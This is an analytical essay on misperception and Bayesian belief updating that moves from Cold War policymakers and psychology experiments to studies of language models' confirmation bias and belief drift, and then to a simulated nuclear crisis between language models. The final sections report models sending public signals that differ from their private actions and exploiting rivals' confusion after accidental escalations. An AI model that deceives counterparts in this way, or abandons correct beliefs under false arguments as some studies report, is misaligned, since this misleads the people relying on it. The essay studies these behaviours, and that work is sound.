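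Dulles could thus keep his image of the Soviet Union intact by explaining its better behavior as a result of necessity. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, he attributed this to economic need and suggested that the men might make weapons instead. Holsti, borrowing a phrase from Henry Kissinger, said that Dulles assumed the "inherent bad faith" of the Soviet Union.

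Dulles was not obviously wrong about the troops. Nikita Khrushchev did want more workers, and he expected nuclear weapons to do some of the army's job. But Dulles's way of reasoning left little room for him to discover a real change in Soviet intentions. Bayes' rule shows the problem. Before an event, a person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs she would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose an official puts the chance that Moscow is hostile at 0.90, and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it will refuse to cut its army. If a refusal would raise her estimate to 0.95, a cut must lower it to x, where

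0.90 = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × x

x = 0.825

If she would stay at 0.90 after a cut, a refusal should not make her more suspicious. An official who treats refusals as proof of hostility and cuts as proof of weakness will become more certain whatever Moscow does.

Many people seem to give a rival's hostile moves more weight than its friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans took another state's mobilization of a small part of its army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Under Bayes' rule, one kind of move can be more informative than another, since a state that wants only to be safe may rarely mobilize, while an aggressor may often withdraw troops for show. But if people would have counted a failure to withdraw as evidence of hostility, they must count a withdrawal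 as at least some evidence against it.

Holsti relied on Dulles's public statements. As secretary of state, Dulles wanted Congress and the allies to keep paying for defense, so he had reason to play down Soviet concessions. He could also change his image of the Soviet Union, at least for the worse. According to American Heritage's *Which Way America Dulles Always Knew*, he hoped during the Second World War to cooperate with Moscow afterwards, and his suspicions came largely after the Yalta conference of 1945.

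### Biased assimilation in the laboratory

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) tested whether people judge evidence by its conclusion. They recruited 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it did not.

One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the death penalty. The other compared neighboring states with and without it. Some students read that the before-and-after study supported deterrence, and others read that it found the opposite. Students thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing, whichever design it used. When asked how their opinions had changed, supporters said they now favored the death penalty more, and opponents said they were more against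 it.

Researchers have repeatedly confirmed that people rate studies more highly when the findings match their views. Later work has given less support to the claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart. Lord and his colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, instead of comparing their views before and after. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) and Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao (1996) found that people often say their views have become more extreme, but that direct comparisons show much less of this shift. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, including one on the death penalty. On average, people moved toward the evidence they read, even when it contradicted their earlier beliefs.

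### When discounting surprising evidence is rational

Some political scientists and psychologists replied that even the biased ratings could be rational. Alan Gerber and Donald Green (1999) pointed out that a surprising result gives a person reason to doubt the method that produced it. For example, most people would doubt a thermometer that read 40 degrees in a snowstorm.

In a simple model of this argument, a source reports that a rival is peaceful. The source is equally likely to be well informed, and so always right, or to be guessing at random. If the rival is peaceful, the source says so with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the rival is hostile, the source calls it peaceful only when it guesses wrong, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The report is therefore three times as likely if the rival is peaceful as if it is hostile. The table shows how the report affects two observers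 who start with opposite beliefs.

| | Observer who expects hostility | Observer who expects peace |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival is hostile, before | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the source is well informed, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the source is well informed, after | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Chance that the rival is hostile, after | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The suspicious observer now thinks the source is probably guessing, and the trusting one thinks it is probably well informed. Both conclusions are reasonable given what each observer believed before. If asked to rate the source, they would show the same disagreement that Lord and his colleagues found. But both observers also now think the rival is more likely to be peaceful than they did before. Doubting a surprising report is reasonable, but in this model it does not justify ignoring the report.

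The model also doesn't explain why balanced evidence would make people's beliefs diverge. If a second source of the same kind reported that the rival is hostile, both observers would return to their original beliefs. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp (2014) showed that two rational people's beliefs can diverge if they disagree about what a piece of evidence means. For example, if one official thinks rivals make concessions when they want peace and another thinks they do so to buy time, the same concession will reassure the first and alarm the second. Their disagreement then depends on their theories of why rivals make concessions, which they could test against other cases.

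Lord, Ross and Lepper also accepted that people may reasonably doubt a surprising result. They criticized their student participants for using their beliefs to decide which study was better and then treating that study as new support for the same beliefs.

### Five reports

An observer can also go wrong by judging each report alone. Suppose a government puts the odds that a rival is hostile at 9 to 1. Over several months it receives five independent reports, each of which favors the view that the rival is peaceful by 2 to 1. The odds after all five should be

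9 × (1/2)⁵ = 9/32 ≈ 0.28

which is a probability of 0.22.

| Reports received | Odds of hostility | Probability if the government counts each report | Probability if it dismisses each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.13 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.56 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.28 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

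The government that dismisses the reports can defend each dismissal. One report at 2 to 1 is too weak to overturn odds of 9 to 1, and after the first report the rival is still probably hostile. The government's mistake is to go back to 9 to 1 before it reads the next report instead of starting from 4.5 to 1.

Bayes' rule gives 0.22 whether the reports come one at a time or all together. According to hypothesis 3, people are more likely to change their minds when contradictory information comes all at once. This would happen if, for instance, an official ignored any evidence weaker than 10 to 1. If the reports came one at a time, she would ignore each of them and stay at 0.90. If all five came in one file, their combined strength would be 32 to 1, and she would move to 0.22.

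The government that stays at 0.90 would be closer to right if the reports were not independent. If all five repeated one informant's story, they should count as one report, which would lower the estimate only to 0.82. A government with stronger grounds for its first belief could also weigh five independent reports correctly and still think the rival was probably hostile. Starting from odds of 99 to 1, it would end at about 3 to 1, or 0.76. A historian who knows only that a government kept its opinion therefore can't tell whether the government was biased.

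### Signals, offers and groups

A rival that wants to change its image needs to provide evidence that is harder to dismiss than a weak report. In 1982 Jervis inferred from cognitive psychology that a state with a reputation for weakness will find that reputation very hard to change, because others will not take its statements or symbolic gestures seriously. He also inferred that a state with a reputation for firmness can safely avoid some confrontations. He called these ideas plausible but said they lacked empirical evidence.

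*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) tested reassurance in two survey experiments with Americans on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals of Iran's good intentions mostly persuaded those who needed reassurance least, so the signals divided Americans further. This is a problem for theories in which a signal persuades because it is costly to send, since the people a rival most needs to convince may be the ones who doubt that the signal was costly.

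People also judge an offer by who makes it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked people in the San Francisco area about a plan for large nuclear arms reductions. Of those told it came from President Reagan, 90 percent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44 percent of those told the same plan came from Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of this caution was reasonable, because a Soviet leader would be unlikely to propose a plan that was bad for his own country.

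Discussion with advisers may not reduce reactive devaluation. Kertzer and colleagues found that it and other biases were as strong in groups as in individuals, and that diverse groups did about as well as more uniform ones.

Groups may even hold on to a first impression more firmly than individuals do. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes asked individuals and small groups to judge how determined an adversary was, then gave them new information. The groups began with significantly higher estimates of the adversary's resolve and changed them less. The researchers concluded that in small groups, first impressions may matter more than any later signal, costly or not.

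Smaller changes are not always a sign of bias. A group that has pooled what its members know may have good reason to trust its first estimate. A higher starting point also leaves less room to rise. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 raises a belief of 0.50 by 17 points, to 0.67, but raises a belief of 0.70 by only 12 points, to 0.82. But if the groups' first estimates were too high and they gave little weight to later evidence, they would stay wrong for longer than individuals would.

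### Safeguards

Jervis did not think leaders could free themselves of their theories, but he suggested ways to make them aware of other interpretations. The simplest was to remember that an inference may seem obvious only because of what one already believes. Such a general reminder may not help much. When Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) repeated the death penalty experiment, telling some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible made no difference. They asked others to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These participants no longer favored the study that agreed with them.

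Jervis also advised leaders to state their assumptions and predictions before events occur, and to say what would count against their view. In 1915 the British planned to send a fleet through the Dardanelles, assuming that its arrival at Constantinople would set off a revolution. If they had written that assumption down, someone might have asked for evidence.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes trying a version of this with political experts. He asked them in advance how likely certain events would be if their own view of a country was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Their answers gave him the likelihood ratios that historians lack, so he could check whether the experts updated properly. Even after giving these answers, the experts changed their minds less than the answers required when events went against them. Those who explained most things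 with one big idea changed least. Many said that they had almost been right, or that their prediction would still come true.

Organizations can become attached to an image too, and Jervis wanted leaders to prevent this. Allen Dulles, John Foster Dulles's brother and a former director of the CIA, had argued that the agency could be impartial because it did not make policy. Jervis replied that the CIA would lose its special place in the government if espionage and covert action stopped being vital to American security, so it had an interest in seeing the world as one in which they were vital.

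Jervis's last suggestion was to have devil's advocates, whose job is to look for evidence for an unpopular view. In 1962 several Soviet ships with unusually large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, which meant their cargo was bulky but light. Jervis thought only someone trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice this and think of missiles.

An advocate's conclusion is not evidence in itself, because she would argue for it whatever the truth was. A leader can learn only from the facts the advocate finds, such as the height of the ships in the water. The same limit applies to Jervis's other example, that the attack on Pearl Harbor might have been less of a surprise if it had been someone's job to predict it. If a government had appointed an advocate for every possible target, it would have heard many confident warnings in 1941, and nearly all of them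 would have been wrong.

Experiments suggest that devil's advocates help, but less than genuine dissenters. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) found that groups of business students made better recommendations on a case when some members had to criticize the others' proposals than when the group sought consensus. The consensus groups enjoyed the work more. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) gave groups of managers a business decision and let them choose what further information to read. Groups whose members already agreed mostly chose articles that supported their preference. A devil's advocate reduced this bias somewhat, and genuine disagreement reduced it more. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a role-played dissenter could lead people to think of more arguments for their original view.

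Jervis had expected this in 1968, when he wrote that advocates would probably be more effective if they believed the views they defended. But a leader can neutralize a sincere critic by treating him as a devil's advocate. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against escalating the war in Vietnam because he thought it would fail. Lyndon Johnson's administration came to regard him as its official doubter, so his colleagues could listen to him, feel that they had considered the other side, and carry on.

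Israel has tried a permanent office of this kind. Before the war of October 1973, its military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, so it took Egyptian preparations along the Suez Canal for an exercise. After the war, it set up a small unit to argue against its own prevailing assessments. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas took Israel by surprise. Having people argue the opposite view did not ensure that those in charge would believe it, but the unit may have prevented other mistakes, so this one failure does not show that it was useless.

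## Whether language models hold on to their first beliefs

Researchers use the term "confirmation bias" for at least three things a language model might do. It might choose tests likely to confirm its current guess, give too little weight to evidence against a belief, or defend an answer because it has already given it. The second is closest to the assimilation Jervis described in governments. A model can do one without the others. In many experiments, models make the opposite mistake and give up a correct belief as soon as someone objects.

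### Choosing what to test

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" could propose 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" every time. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 found it eventually. Those six had proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

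*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapted the task for language models. It tested 11 setups, counting a model with and without thinking mode as two, and each setup played 80 games of up to 45 turns. One game might start from 79, 43, 31. The hidden rule could be that all the numbers are prime, that at least one is prime, that all are positive, or that none is larger than the one before. If a model guesses "descending primes" and tests 61, 41, 29, the answer will be "yes" under all four rules, so it won't help the model choose between them. The answer to 60, 40, 20 would rule out two of the four.

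In every setup, the model proposed fewer tests that contradicted its guess than tests that fitted it, with between 14 and 72 contradicting tests for every 100 fitting ones. Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In "think in opposites", the model takes a property of its last set and proposes a set with the opposite property. In "dual goal", it looks for two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for all other sets, called MED, so a set that breaks one rule is an example of the other. The table shows the average results.

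| Instructions | Rule found, without thinking mode | Rule found, with thinking mode | Contradicting tests per 100 fitting, without | Contradicting tests per 100 fitting, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 42% | 44 | 30 |
| Think in opposites | 25% | 55% | 50 | 46 |
| Dual goal | 13% | 57% | 46 | 65 |

Both remedies raised success in thinking mode, from 42 to 56 percent on average. Without it, thinking in opposites helped a little but the dual goal lowered success, perhaps because tracking two rules was too much for models that could not write out their reasoning.

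With thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41 percent of games, compared with 33 percent with it off, although its contradicting tests fell from 50 to 14 per 100. Thinking mode did not lead to better tests, so the model presumably made better guesses from the answers it got.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987) pointed out that a test that fits the current guess can still be useful, because it can refute a guess that is too broad. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "even numbers going up by two", the set 1, 5, 9 fits the guess and gets a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues, like Wason, mostly used broad rules, for which tests that contradict the guess work better. The models' habit of choosing tests that fit their guess hurt their results in these games, but it might have helped with narrower rules.

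### Discounting contrary evidence

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested what models do with evidence they did not choose. Their puzzles use general rules that have exceptions, like "birds fly", but the rules are about invented things with names such as "Kitylu", so a model cannot rely on anything it learned in training. The model answers whether a conclusion holds, then receives new facts one at a time and answers again after each one. In some puzzles it also labels each fact as strengthening or weakening the conclusion. A program computes the correct answers from the rules.

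Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases in which the model had just answered "yes":

bias gap = accuracy when the new fact supports the "yes" − accuracy when it defeats the "yes"

The table gives the gap in percentage points for some of the models. In default puzzles, a chain of general rules leads to the conclusion. In inheritance puzzles, members of a category share its properties unless something blocks them.

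| Model | Default puzzles | Inheritance puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 comparisons, although one of the 17 was Qwen3-32B's gap of less than one point in thinking mode. GPT-5.1 did worst, giving the correct answer only 3.5 percent of the time when a new fact defeated its "yes" in a default puzzle. A government can defend dismissing several weak reports one by one, but that defense does not apply to these models, because under the rules a single fact was enough to defeat the conclusion.

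Some models correctly identified a fact as evidence against the conclusion but still did not change their answer. GPT-5-mini identified such facts correctly 95 percent of the time, but correctly revised its "yes" answer only 20 percent of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85 and 15 percent.

The gap could also arise without attachment to a belief, if a model repeats its last answer without working anything out. It would then be right when the new fact supports that answer and wrong otherwise. A general preference for saying "yes" would have the same effect. Sadhu and colleagues could have separated this preference from clinging to a belief by giving a model that had answered "no" a fact that makes the conclusion true, but their five conditions did not include this case. They also did not give the puzzles to people, so we do not know whether people would do better.

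### Defending an earlier answer

A model has no memory of its previous answer unless the answer is in its context window. This allowed Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) to run an experiment that would be impossible with people, described in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again with the first answer either shown or hidden. They sometimes added advice that agreed or disagreed with the first answer, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy.

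Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the answer was visible and no advice contradicted it, the model never changed its answer. Seeing the earlier answer should not have made the model more confident, because it contained no new evidence. But some of the difference is harmless, because an unsure model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice, and sticking to a visible answer prevents this.

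The same models overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 75 percent sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule gives

(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.29

which is a probability of 56 percent, so the model should just keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice lowered models' confidence by more than Bayes' rule allows, and that models gave it much more weight than supporting advice. A model can therefore be stubborn when nobody objects and give way too easily when somebody does.

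Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, studied whether a model comes to hold a position after arguing for it on request. People who freely agree to write an essay against their own view often move toward the essay's position. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict, which they reduce by changing the attitude. People who are ordered to write the essay usually change much less, because they can attribute what they wrote to the order.

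Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about statistics. They then asked it to rate Putin, telling it to rely on its broad knowledge and not on the earlier task. Its ratings moved strongly toward the position it had argued. In a second study with 900 conversations, they either told GPT-4o which essay to write or said that it could choose but that one kind would be more useful. The average ratings after favorable and hostile essays differed by 1.76 standard deviations when GPT-4o had no choice and by 2.32 when it seemed to have one.

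Lehr and colleagues took the effect of choice as a sign of something like a human sense of self, but about three quarters of the difference appeared without any choice, unlike the usual result in people. They also noted that the effects were far larger than in human experiments, but this comparison is misleading because they measured the effects against the variation among repeated answers from one model, which is probably much smaller than the variation among people.

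Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study but had the user supply the essay in some conversations. The ratings still moved toward the essay, so GPT-4o did not need to have written it. They did not vary choice, and could say only that models often respond to small changes in wording for no obvious reason. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues replied in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and offered new data that they said refuted the criticism. Offering the model a choice about an essay that the user then supplies would help to settle the question. If choice still made a difference, the model's feeling responsible for what it had written could not be the reason.

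Neither side's experiments show a model holding on to its first belief. GPT-4o's view of Putin changed from its usual one to match the latest text in its context window.

### Beliefs that shift too easily

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after an activity. The questions were about moral dilemmas and whether to help with risky requests when the activity was a debate or an attempt at persuasion, and about politics when it was reading or research. The table shows how often the models' stated positions changed.

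| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 73% | 14% | 2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25% | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 38% | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 24% | 7% | 5% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27% | 11% |

Models' views shifted toward the politics of the texts they read. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to a question, the shifts did not consistently shrink, so the models were apparently not just learning relevant facts. The models' actions changed too. After persuasion, GPT-5 switched sides in 43 percent of tasks in which it had to act on its position.

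Changing one's mind about a moral dilemma after hearing a good argument is not a mistake. Some of GPT-5's changes may even have made it more cautious, because Claude often refused the risky requests, and its refusals tended to persuade its partner that the requests were harmful.

Mistakes are easier to identify when the model starts with a correct answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, gave six models several rounds of false arguments about facts, medical research and hate speech. Llama 3.2-3B abandoned its answer almost every time, and 82.5 percent of its changes came after the first argument. GPT-4o-mini was the most resistant, averaging 72 out of 100 for resistance, but it scored only 43 on medical questions. The comparison may favor GPT-4o-mini, since Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, had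 answered with at least 95 percent confidence. Larger models were not always more resistant, as Qwen 2.5-72B scored 32 while Qwen 2.5-7B, a tenth of its size, scored 49.

A model that never changes its beliefs is no better than one that changes them too easily, so researchers need to measure both errors. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tried to do this for models' estimates of a user's views. Seven models, mostly from 2024, read simulated conversations of 10 to 50 sessions and estimated what the user currently believed. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its estimate more selectively than GPT-4o. The share of sessions in which Claude changed its estimate was 63 percentage points higher when the user had met new evidence than when nothing relevant had happened, compared with 42 points for GPT-4o.

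Myakala and colleagues also reported a trade-off between following real changes in a user's views and resisting drift. GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude scored 0.74 and 0.81. But among the other five models, those that followed changes better also resisted drift better. The formula for drift is also flawed, because it gives any model a perfect score when the user's views stay exactly the same and takes points from a model that correctly follows a slight change.

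Chen and colleagues compared language models with people on an online forum where users say when a reply has changed their mind. Half of the replies in the sample had persuaded the person who posted the original opinion. When playing that person, GLM-4.7 accepted about 33 percent of the replies and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite about 80 percent. Neither was good at identifying the persuasive replies, and even the best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. Models have evidently not learned a single level of stubbornness from human writing.

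### When models cling and when they drift

Models seem to underreact to a fact when they have to work out its consequences, and to overreact when another speaker tells them they are wrong. Post-training that rewards agreeing with users may contribute to the overreaction, but the models Kumaran tested also gave way to an adviser presented as another model. The number of objectors also matters. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash generally held its position until more than 70 percent of the other agents disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini gave way at 40 to 50 percent. These studies used different models and tasks, so a better test would give one model the same fact twice, once as a line in a file and once as another agent's objection.

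Beliefs learned in training can be very stable. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) challenged four models on 12 health claims, citing sources that ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization and evidence that ranged from a small pilot study to a large controlled trial. The models hardly changed their positions on clearly false claims. They changed them more on claims that exaggerated something true or allowed no exceptions, for which a milder position was often reasonable. But Huang's smaller models gave up well-established facts, so beliefs learned in training are not always stable. Beliefs that exist only in the context window can also be hard to change. Many of Sadhu's models failed to revise beliefs they had just formed about invented things.

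The order of questions can create or hide a bias. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked whether the conclusion held before asking how the new fact affected it. When they reversed the order, Qwen3-32B's gap without thinking mode rose from 67 to 82 points, and the gap of one version of Gemma 4, which had seemed unbiased, rose from −1 to 26. Models also became worse at recognizing that a fact weakened their conclusion. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on that question fell from 97 to 26 percent. Huang and colleagues found that asking models to state their confidence made them give in sooner, so prompting a model to reflect on its belief is not a dependable safeguard.

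Thinking mode helped most when it was hard to work out what a fact implied, as in the default puzzles. It did not make Qwen3-32B choose more informative tests. Two models that reason before answering also kept some of the biases. GPT-5-mini had a gap of 67 points in the default puzzles, and OpenAI's o1-preview favored its own answers when it could see them and overreacted to criticism.

### What a test with a rival would need

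None of these experiments shows whether a model would keep a false image of a hostile government. In the number games, testing the rule does not change it, but a government that tests a rival's intentions by sending warships may change them. In the logic puzzles, the rules fix what each fact means. Assimilation mostly concerns ambiguous facts, such as Khrushchev's troop cuts, so a model could solve every puzzle and still mistake a rival's concession for a trick. The Putin essays concerned a political leader, but the ratings measured approval of him, not beliefs about what he would do. BeliefShift comes closer because the model has to update its picture of another person, though a user who states her views openly is much easier to read than a rival. Simulated crises add an opponent who reacts and can change.

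A simpler test could give a model one of two histories of an invented state, one suggesting hostility and the other a wish for security, followed by the same partial troop withdrawal. In separate context windows, the model would say how likely the withdrawal was if the state was hostile and if it only wanted to be safe. Suppose it had put the chance of hostility at 80 percent and gave 0.3 and 0.6 for the withdrawal. Its estimate should then fall to 67 percent:

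(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.6) = 2

If the model stayed at 80 percent, it would be discounting evidence it had judged informative. If it rated the withdrawal as equally likely either way, but only after reading the hostile history, it would be interpreting the evidence to fit its image of the state. The histories must not mention earlier feints or broken promises, because those would give the model a good reason to distrust the withdrawal.

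## Misperception between language models in simulated crises

In a simulated crisis, a model has to predict what a rival will do, and the rival's next move shows whether the prediction was right. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of opposing nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Payne thought the results supported Jervis's work on misperception. The models did misjudge one another, but they did not share one bias, and several of Payne's examples have simpler explanations.

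### How the game worked

The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has more nuclear weapons, and State Beta has a larger army. They compete for territory, and a side wins outright if its lead reaches five points. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side with more territory won.

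Each turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assesses the situation, the rival's honesty and how well each side understands the other. In the forecast phase, it predicts the rival's action and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. In the decision phase, it writes a public signal stating what it intends to do and chooses a private action, which may be different. Both sides decide at the same time and see each other's signals only on the next turn, so neither can use a signal to warn the other about that turn's action.

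The models choose from 30 actions, which range from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000 for scoring, but the models see only the descriptions. A formal protest is 3, a full conventional war 100, a first tactical nuclear strike 450 and an all-out nuclear attack 1,000. The side that takes the more aggressive action usually gains territory.

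### Forecasts that erred in different directions

Payne scored each forecast by subtracting the predicted action from the actual one. A positive error means the rival was more aggressive than the model predicted.

| Model | Average size of error | Average error | Average error when it underestimated | Implied share of forecasts that were too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | +135 | 52% |
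| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | +172 | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | +179 | 26% |

Payne labels the figures of 135 to 179 points "optimism bias". But they average only the forecasts that were too low, so they would be positive even for a forecaster who usually overestimated aggression. By this measure, GPT-5.2 looks like the least optimistic of the three models. The average over all forecasts is more informative, and it shows that GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its rivals' aggression, Gemini tended to overestimate it, and Claude did neither.

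The last column follows from the others, if they all cover the same forecasts:

share too low = (average size + average error) / (2 × average underestimate)

Adding the average size of the errors to the average signed error cancels out the overestimates and counts the underestimates twice. Dividing the sum by twice the average underestimate gives the share of estimates that were too low. For GPT-5.2 this is (97 + 43) / (2 × 135), or about 52 percent. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals about twice as often as the other models did, but by less each time.

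Only Gemini overestimated hostility, which Jervis thought was the more common error among decision-makers. Payne compares GPT-5.2 to the leaders who underestimated their opponents' resolve before the First World War. Jervis described leaders who made each mistake, so a model that erred in either direction would have resembled some of them.

Some of GPT-5.2's error may come from the rivals it faced. In the games without a deadline, its own actions averaged 78 points, and Claude's and Gemini's averaged more than 180. A forecaster who expected the same moderate behavior from everyone would underestimate Claude and Gemini and overestimate GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 predicted a player like itself in only one game, while the other two models each faced it in six. Differences in rivals do not explain why Gemini was so much more pessimistic than Claude, because Claude met GPT-5.2 more often in the games where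 GPT-5.2 was most restrained.

The scale also gives nuclear actions most of the weight. All eleven conventional options lie between 3 and 100, but neighboring nuclear options are 50 to 150 points apart. Payne counted a forecast as exact if it was within 50 points, so a forecast of a diplomatic protest would have counted as exact even if the rival sent troops across the border. A model could therefore misjudge a rival badly early in a crisis with little effect on its score.

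### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne added random accidents to the game. When a model chose an action of 125 or more, the level at which nuclear signaling begins, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more aggressive. The chance was higher if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. The model learned that its action had been an accident, but its rival saw only the action. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

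A player with an illusion of transparency would expect its rival to realize the escalation was unintended. Most of the reasoning Payne quotes shows the opposite. Claude noted that its rival did not know about the accident and thought this might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. GPT-5.2 wrote that "Beta may now believe I am willing to escalate unpredictably". Gemini thought its accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and planned to take advantage of that.

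In one quotation, by contrast, Claude worried that an accident "may have revealed my reluctance to intentionally escalate". A rival could learn of this reluctance only if it could tell that the escalation was an accident, or if it saw Claude back down afterwards. It is unclear from the quotation which of these Claude had in mind.

The prompts may have made the right answer easy by inviting the models to consider telling their rivals about an accident, which implies that the rivals did not already know. Models did much better in Ackerman's game when the prompt listed what each player knew. But even when there had been no accident, Payne's models recognized that their rivals could misjudge them. Payne's research summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), quotes Claude explaining that its rival probably expected restraint and that a sudden escalation would exploit this mistake.

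None of the models told its rival that an escalation had been an accident. A player who thought the accident was obvious would see no need to mention it, so this silence is not evidence against the illusion of transparency. The quotations suggest, however, that the models kept quiet because the confusion was useful. An honest player might have stayed silent too, since a rival has little reason to believe an excuse that an aggressor could also give.

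Payne's records would allow a better test. In the reflection phase, every model judged how well its rival could predict its moves, and these judgments could be compared with the accuracy of the rival's forecasts. If models consistently overestimated how predictable they were, that would be evidence of an illusion of transparency. Payne released the full results but did not report this comparison.

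### How rivals explained the accidents

According to Payne, the models treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a consistent bias toward escalation and sent unreliable signals. After another, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, also known as the correspondence bias.

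But blaming Claude was usually reasonable. Let a be the chance of an accident and d the chance that a player deliberately does more than it signaled. If an accident always takes the action above the signal, then

P(accident | action exceeded signal) = a / (a + (1 − a) × d)

Claude exceeded its signals in 60 to 70 percent of its actions above 200 points. With d at 0.6 and a at 0.1, the chance that such an action was an accident is 0.1 / 0.64, or about 16 percent, so a rival who assumed it was deliberate would be wrong about one time in six. For a player who deliberately exceeds its signals only 10 percent of the time, the chance of an accident is 53 percent, and the same assumption would be wrong more often than not. Both quotations Payne gives are about Claude.

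Gemini was also describing a pattern. Even if each turn had a 15 percent chance of an accident, four or more accidents in five turns would happen only about once in 450 times, so most of what Gemini had noticed must have been deliberate. Payne does not say how many of the 46 accidents led a rival to consider that something might have gone wrong. Comparing that number for honest and dishonest players would show whether the models were biased or merely unlucky.

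The accidents in Payne's simulations represented unauthorized actions as well as technical failures. A model that mistook an accident for its rival's policy was therefore in much the same position as Kennedy's advisers after the U-2 was shot down over Cuba, except that the advisers knew of a similar lapse on their own side. The paper does not specify whether the models had information that their rivals could also have accidents.

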